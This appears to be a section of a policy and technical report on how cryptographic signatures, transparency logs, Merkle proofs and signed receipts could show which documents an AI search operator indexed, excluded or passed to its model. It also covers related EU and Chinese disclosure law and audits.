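| Truth | What the document says is correct | No cryptographic method | Experts and independent sources | Not applicable |

### Signed documents

To prove origin, a publisher signs a text with a private key, and readers check the signature with the matching public key. An ordinary encrypted connection to a website isn't enough, because it lets the browser verify which site is sending the page but leaves the reader with no proof to show others later. Content credentials, an industry standard for files such as photographs and videos, attach a signed record of who produced a file and how they edited it.

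A signature on a whole page no longer matches once the system cuts the page into passages. A Merkle tree solves this, because the publisher can sign the root and each passage can carry the few hashes that connect it to that root. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol by Shukla and Joshi that attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to every retrieved passage. The system makes a claim only if all the passages supporting it pass the check, and otherwise abstains.

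A signature links a document to a key but doesn't show that the document is true. The Kalamazoo Beacon, the site that posed as a local newspaper, could create a key and sign all its stories. Readers could then check that the same key signed every story, but they wouldn't know who held it. Verifying the signer's identity doesn't show that a document is accurate either, since a drug maker can sign its own misleading press release.

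Requiring signatures would also reduce coverage, because a patient group that had never set up a key would drop out of the collection. A well-funded propaganda operation could easily sign its pages.

### Receipts from a public log

Proving that no documents were left out requires a list that the operator doesn't control. Certificate Transparency, a website security system, is a useful model. Browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm which key belongs to which website. A careless or dishonest authority could give an impostor a certificate, so public logs record the certificates and the real owner can spot a false one. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates. It also cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

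A transparency log for documents could work the same way. A publisher would submit a page's address, date and hash, and receive a signed receipt. Under RFC 9162, a standard for Certificate Transparency, the receipt commits the log to adding the entry within a fixed time. If the entry is missing after that deadline, the publisher can use the signed receipt to prove the failure. *Pirateship* (2026) describes a ledger with similar receipts and calls them transferable evidence because the holder can use them to convince others.

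The log is accountable only for what it signs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) points out that a certificate's receipt covers the certificate's own fields but not the chain of authorities behind it. If a document log signed only a page's address, it could store a different version of the text without contradicting the receipt, so the receipt must include a hash of the text.

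Certificate logs accept only certificates that trace back to a known authority. A document log would need a similar rule against spam, such as requiring publishers to prove that they control their domain. But this gives whoever applies the rule a new way to exclude publishers, and a publisher whose submission is refused has no receipt to support a complaint. Publishers should therefore have several logs to choose from.

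A log also can't show that the operator used the documents in it. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) makes the general point that an application has to supply its own rules about which records ought to exist. For retrieval, the operator could promise to index every logged document within seven days or publish a reason for leaving it out. Let *L* be the logged documents whose deadline has passed, *I* the documents in the index and *X* those on the published exclusion list. The promise is then

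*L* ⊆ *I* ∪ *X*

A document that is in *L* but in neither *I* nor *X* is an unexplained exclusion.

### Proving that a document is absent

An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that a document is present, but not that it is absent, because the document could be anywhere in the tree. Sorting the entries solves this. Suppose each document has a number derived from its hash, and the tree holds 12, 31, 47 and 80 in that order. To prove that document 40 is absent, the operator shows that 31 is in the second position and 47 is in the third, which leaves no position where 40 could be.

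This fails if the operator secretly stores the entries out of order, for example as 12, 31, 47, 40. Either an auditor must check the whole order, or the tree must allow only one position for each document. In the second design, the binary digits of the document's hash determine the path down from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right. If the position at the end of that path is empty, the document is not in the tree.

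Proofs of absence could also let a medical service show that it no longer uses a retracted study, or let a search company show a publisher that it has honoured an opt-out. In both cases, the operator must also show that the tree matches the index it searches, since a document can be in a committed collection and still be impossible to find.

### When the operator shows two versions

An operator could keep two trees and show publishers one that contains the registry entry and users one that doesn't. Each group's checks would pass. Independent watchers can catch this by collecting and comparing the signed roots, because two different roots that the operator signed for the same date prove cheating. For the log itself, watchers can also demand a consistency proof, which shows that a later version only adds to an earlier one.

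Occasional comparisons are weak against an operator who lies to only a few people. If a share *f* of people see the false version and *w* watchers each receive a version at random, then

*P*(watchers see both versions) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ʷ − *f*ʷ

When *f* is 1%, ten watchers have only a 10% chance of noticing, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

A better design makes the user's software reject any root that too few watchers have signed. If a root needs signatures from *t* of the *n* watchers, two conflicting roots can both get enough only if at least 2*t* − *n* watchers sign both, which an honest watcher would refuse to do. When three of five must sign, one dishonest watcher may be enough. Requiring four of five means the operator needs three dishonest watchers, but two offline watchers can then block every update.

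A log may not return every record a watcher asks for. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes receipts for the actions of AI agents, describes a log that holds 20 matching records but returns only ten, all of which pass every check. One remedy is to send each record to several independent logs, so that a single dishonest log can't suppress it. The accompanying software does not itself guarantee complete results.

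### How a publisher would prove an exclusion

Suppose an operator has made the seven-day promise, and the trial registry suspects that the operator is leaving out the registry's entry on the stopped trial.

1. On 1 March, the registry submits the entry to two logs and keeps the receipts, which promise inclusion within 24 hours.
2. On 9 March, after the operator's deadline, the registry obtains a proof that the entry is in the log, under a root that enough watchers have signed.
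3. It asks the operator to prove whether the entry is in the index and whether it is on the exclusion list, using the commitments for that date.

| Operator's reply | What the registry can conclude |
|---|---|
| The entry is in the index | The operator did not exclude it from the collection, so ranking or a badly formed index may explain its absence from answers |
| It is not in the index but is on the exclusion list | The operator has given a reason, which the registry can contest |
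| It is in neither | The operator broke its promise, and anyone can check the proof |
| No reply by the deadline | The operator has failed the audit, but the registry has not proved an exclusion |

An unexplained exclusion still doesn't prove a motive, because a failed download would look the same. The operator could also avoid detection by listing every unwelcome document under a vague reason such as "low quality". The promise is therefore much stronger if the operator may give only reasons from its published source policy. A publisher also has to submit its documents before any dispute arises, which small publishers may not know to do.

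### A defined collection and the open web

An operator can certify its index's coverage only against a list of documents. Suppose a registry publishes a root for its 40 entries on CCR8 trials. The operator proves that 37 are in its index and gives reasons for excluding the other three. Anyone can check this entry by entry. Matching the totals would not be enough, because the operator could replace a missing entry with an irrelevant one.

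Nobody has a complete list of pages on the open web. Pages appear and change constantly, some load only after a login, and one site can generate endless pages, such as an online calendar with a page for every future date. A crawler's operator cannot prove that it has found every page, and a submission log omits pages that nobody submitted. A web search company could certify at most that it had indexed every page in certain logs by a certain date, or explained why a page was absent.

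If a search were certified to cover the whole registry, a model could report that the registry lists no other stopped trials, but after a web search it could report only that it had found none.

A certificate of coverage can also mislead if the operator defines the collection it covers. The operator could decline to license the journals that publish critical studies, for example, and then certify complete coverage of "all our licensed journals". Someone else should therefore choose the collection, or at least be able to object to it.

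### From the search results to the prompt

After a correct search over a complete collection, the operator can still drop a passage before the model sees it. To tie the logged passages to the prompt, the operator could give the user a signed receipt with each answer:

receipt = Sign(query hash, index commitment, passages root, prompt hash, answer hash, time)

The passages root is a Merkle root of the passages in the order the model received them, so dropping or swapping a passage would change the root. *MutMem* (2026), a system for AI agents' stored memories, signs a similar record of the order, identity and content of whatever an agent retrieves. A search that finds nothing also gets a root, so the operator can't later pass off an empty result as a lost record. Numbering the receipts would help expose deletions.

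Conversations are harder to record than single answers. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable transcripts, checks that the rules of the conversation allow each change to the records. It can't use an ordinary transparency log because normal chatbot use can change existing records as well as add new ones.

The operator's signature shows only what the operator claims. The operator could sign a receipt for five passages and give the model four. If the operator rents the model from another company, that company could sign a hash of the prompt it received, and the operator would then need the company's help to lie. When one company runs both the search and the model, outsiders need stronger evidence.

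*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close several such methods are to use. It estimates that running the model in an enclave that outsiders can check is two to three years away, mainly because providers have not built it into their products. Hardware certificates that tie each output to its input and model need roughly five to ten years of research. Zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models are also at the research stage, because they take far too much computation to be commercially viable. None of these methods would show that the model used a passage it received. Showing that requires tests like those of Faizan and Alharthi.

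Receipts can reveal what a user asked. A short question is easy to guess from its hash, because anyone can hash "symptoms of HIV" and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the question before hashing it prevents this. The user can reveal the number to an auditor later, but the auditor then learns what the user asked. This is acceptable for a complaint the user chooses to make, but not for routine checks on everyone.

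Privacy rules can also lead operators to delete the evidence. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers an option to retain nothing. A user who complains after the operator deletes its records could have a valid receipt but no stored passages to check it against, so the deadline for complaints must fall before then.

Trade secrecy is a different difficulty, because a prompt also contains the operator's own instructions, which the operator may not want to disclose. If the operator hashes each part separately and reveals only the passages, the hidden part could still contain an instruction to ignore one of them, as Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump did for a whole class of sources. So somebody outside the company has to read the instructions, even if only under a confidentiality agreement.

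### What the large providers offer

Ansari reviewed the documentation of Amazon's AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI as it stood on 22 May 2026. All four offer some form of retrieval logging or source citation, but none offers cryptographic provenance for the collections its models search. The models generate the citations, and the logs are not tamper-evident.

Ansari still rates retrieval logging as "currently deployable", which means only that a commercial version exists. A separate assessment considered 12 combinations of who might cheat and how capable they are, six of which did not apply to logging. Of the remaining six, logging was partly adequate in four, inadequate in two and adequate in none.

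Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. These signatures let the provider confirm that a customer has returned the reasoning unaltered, but they don't let an outsider verify which documents the model received.

The review covers what companies documented, not how their systems behaved, and it examined AWS in less detail than the others. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly on five. One of the two disagreements was about signing, which the second rater considered less mature. The finding about cryptographic provenance is more reliable than the ratings because it depends on whether a feature exists, not on how good it is.

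### Credibility scores are votes

Liu and colleagues propose a system for certifying documents as credible, called TrustRAG. It is unrelated to the defence against planted documents of the same name. Experts score each document before the search may use it. Zero-knowledge proofs show that every score comes from an authorised expert and lies in the permitted range, without revealing who gave it. A group of computers adds up the hidden scores, and several blockchains (shared records that are hard to alter) store the results. Anyone can then recompute the ranking.

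This proves the result of a vote. Liu and colleagues state that a high score reflects the committee's endorsement, not truth, and they assume that enough participants are honest. They can check for omissions only within a set of blockchains that the service and the verifier agreed on in advance. The check cannot detect a missing document that nobody registered there, so documents can still be excluded before commitment.

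A vote can still be informative. If five experts each independently judge documents correctly 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. But if all five rely on the same mistaken article, the majority is no better than one expert. Secret ballots protect experts from pressure, but they also stop readers from noticing that most of the committee has worked for the drug maker.

DeRAG, another system that Liu and colleagues describe, adapts a network built to report financial prices. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a wrong verdict on a document may go unnoticed for years, while a wrong price soon conflicts with market trades.

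### What the law requires operators to disclose

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation requires search engines to publish the main factors that determine their rankings and to explain whether payment can affect those rankings. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they do not have to reveal their algorithms. If a search engine delists a business's site because of a third party's complaint, the site's owner may inspect the complaint, but the search engine does not have to tell the owner about the delisting. The owner has no similar right when the search engine acts on its own initiative, which is the case that matters most for hidden filtering.

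The EU may soon repeal the P2B Regulation. An outline from the Council of the EU lists the repeal as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation to define a search engine, so lawmakers would have to renegotiate that act first. The Council announced its position on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament still had no position four days later, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

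Newer duties come from the Digital Services Act, under which the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules. It must assess the risks of its service at least once a year, according to the wording reprinted in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*.

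*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that this assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility, because media pluralism is one of the risks listed in the act. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is not settled whether the duties extend to answers given without a search.

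| What the operator must disclose | EU law | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Main ranking factors and the effect of payment | Platform-to-Business Regulation | Everyone |
| A third party's complaint that led to a delisting | Platform-to-Business Regulation | The business that owns the site |
| Evidence of compliance | Digital Services Act | Independent auditors |
| Data for studying systemic risks | Digital Services Act | Researchers who have passed a vetting process |
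| Data that anyone can already see in the product | Digital Services Act | Other researchers, including those at nonprofits |
| A repository of advertisements | Digital Services Act | Everyone |

Under these rules, vetted researchers probably have the best chance of finding hidden filtering. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses this access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks from news sites. The listed disclosures don't give readers the passages that a search dropped, or give publishers the reason their pages are missing from an index.

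According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), China has required visible or embedded labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025, and rules from August 2023 require providers to protect personal information. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year. These rules have purposes other than showing where a model's documents came from or whether any were left out. Readers can learn from a label that a machine wrote the answer, but not which sources it had. Beijing's authorities have also told platforms to get better at detecting banned material, so some filtering there is a legal duty.

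China also has voluntary standards for optimising content for AI answers. Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, explains that they cover visibility measurements, contracts, pricing and manipulation. They are aimed mainly at the companies that sell this service and their customers rather than the operators of AI search.

### Audits as a cheaper substitute

Disclosure and outside audits could achieve much of this at a lower cost. An auditor with legal powers can read the blocklist, question the people who wrote it and examine documents that the operator rejected before building the index, none of which a search proof covers. One inspection can also examine rules that affect every answer, while a search proof covers a single query and can require a very large server.

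Regulators have punished unfair ranking without relying on such proofs. According to the law firm Sorainen, the European Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in two cases in July 2026, one for favouring its own services in search results.

But a disclosure rule does little if nobody enforces it. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes the Platform-to-Business Regulation as dormant for most of its six years. The recent cases it reports, from Italy and France, made the marketplace Refurbed and the travel site Booking change their terms and conditions, but neither case concerned a search engine's rankings. Auditors also depend on records that the operator can edit before the audit.

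Simple cryptography fixes the problem of edited logs for very little money. A service that gives a million answers a day could publish a 32-byte hash of each log entry, which comes to 32 MB a day, or a single Merkle root for all of them. It could do the same for every version of its blocklist. Months later, an auditor can then check that nobody has changed the records since the hashes were published.

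Regulators should therefore require these hashes before they require zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs take more computation, but they make sense when a collection is too sensitive to show to any auditor, or when the two sides of a dispute can't agree on an auditor.
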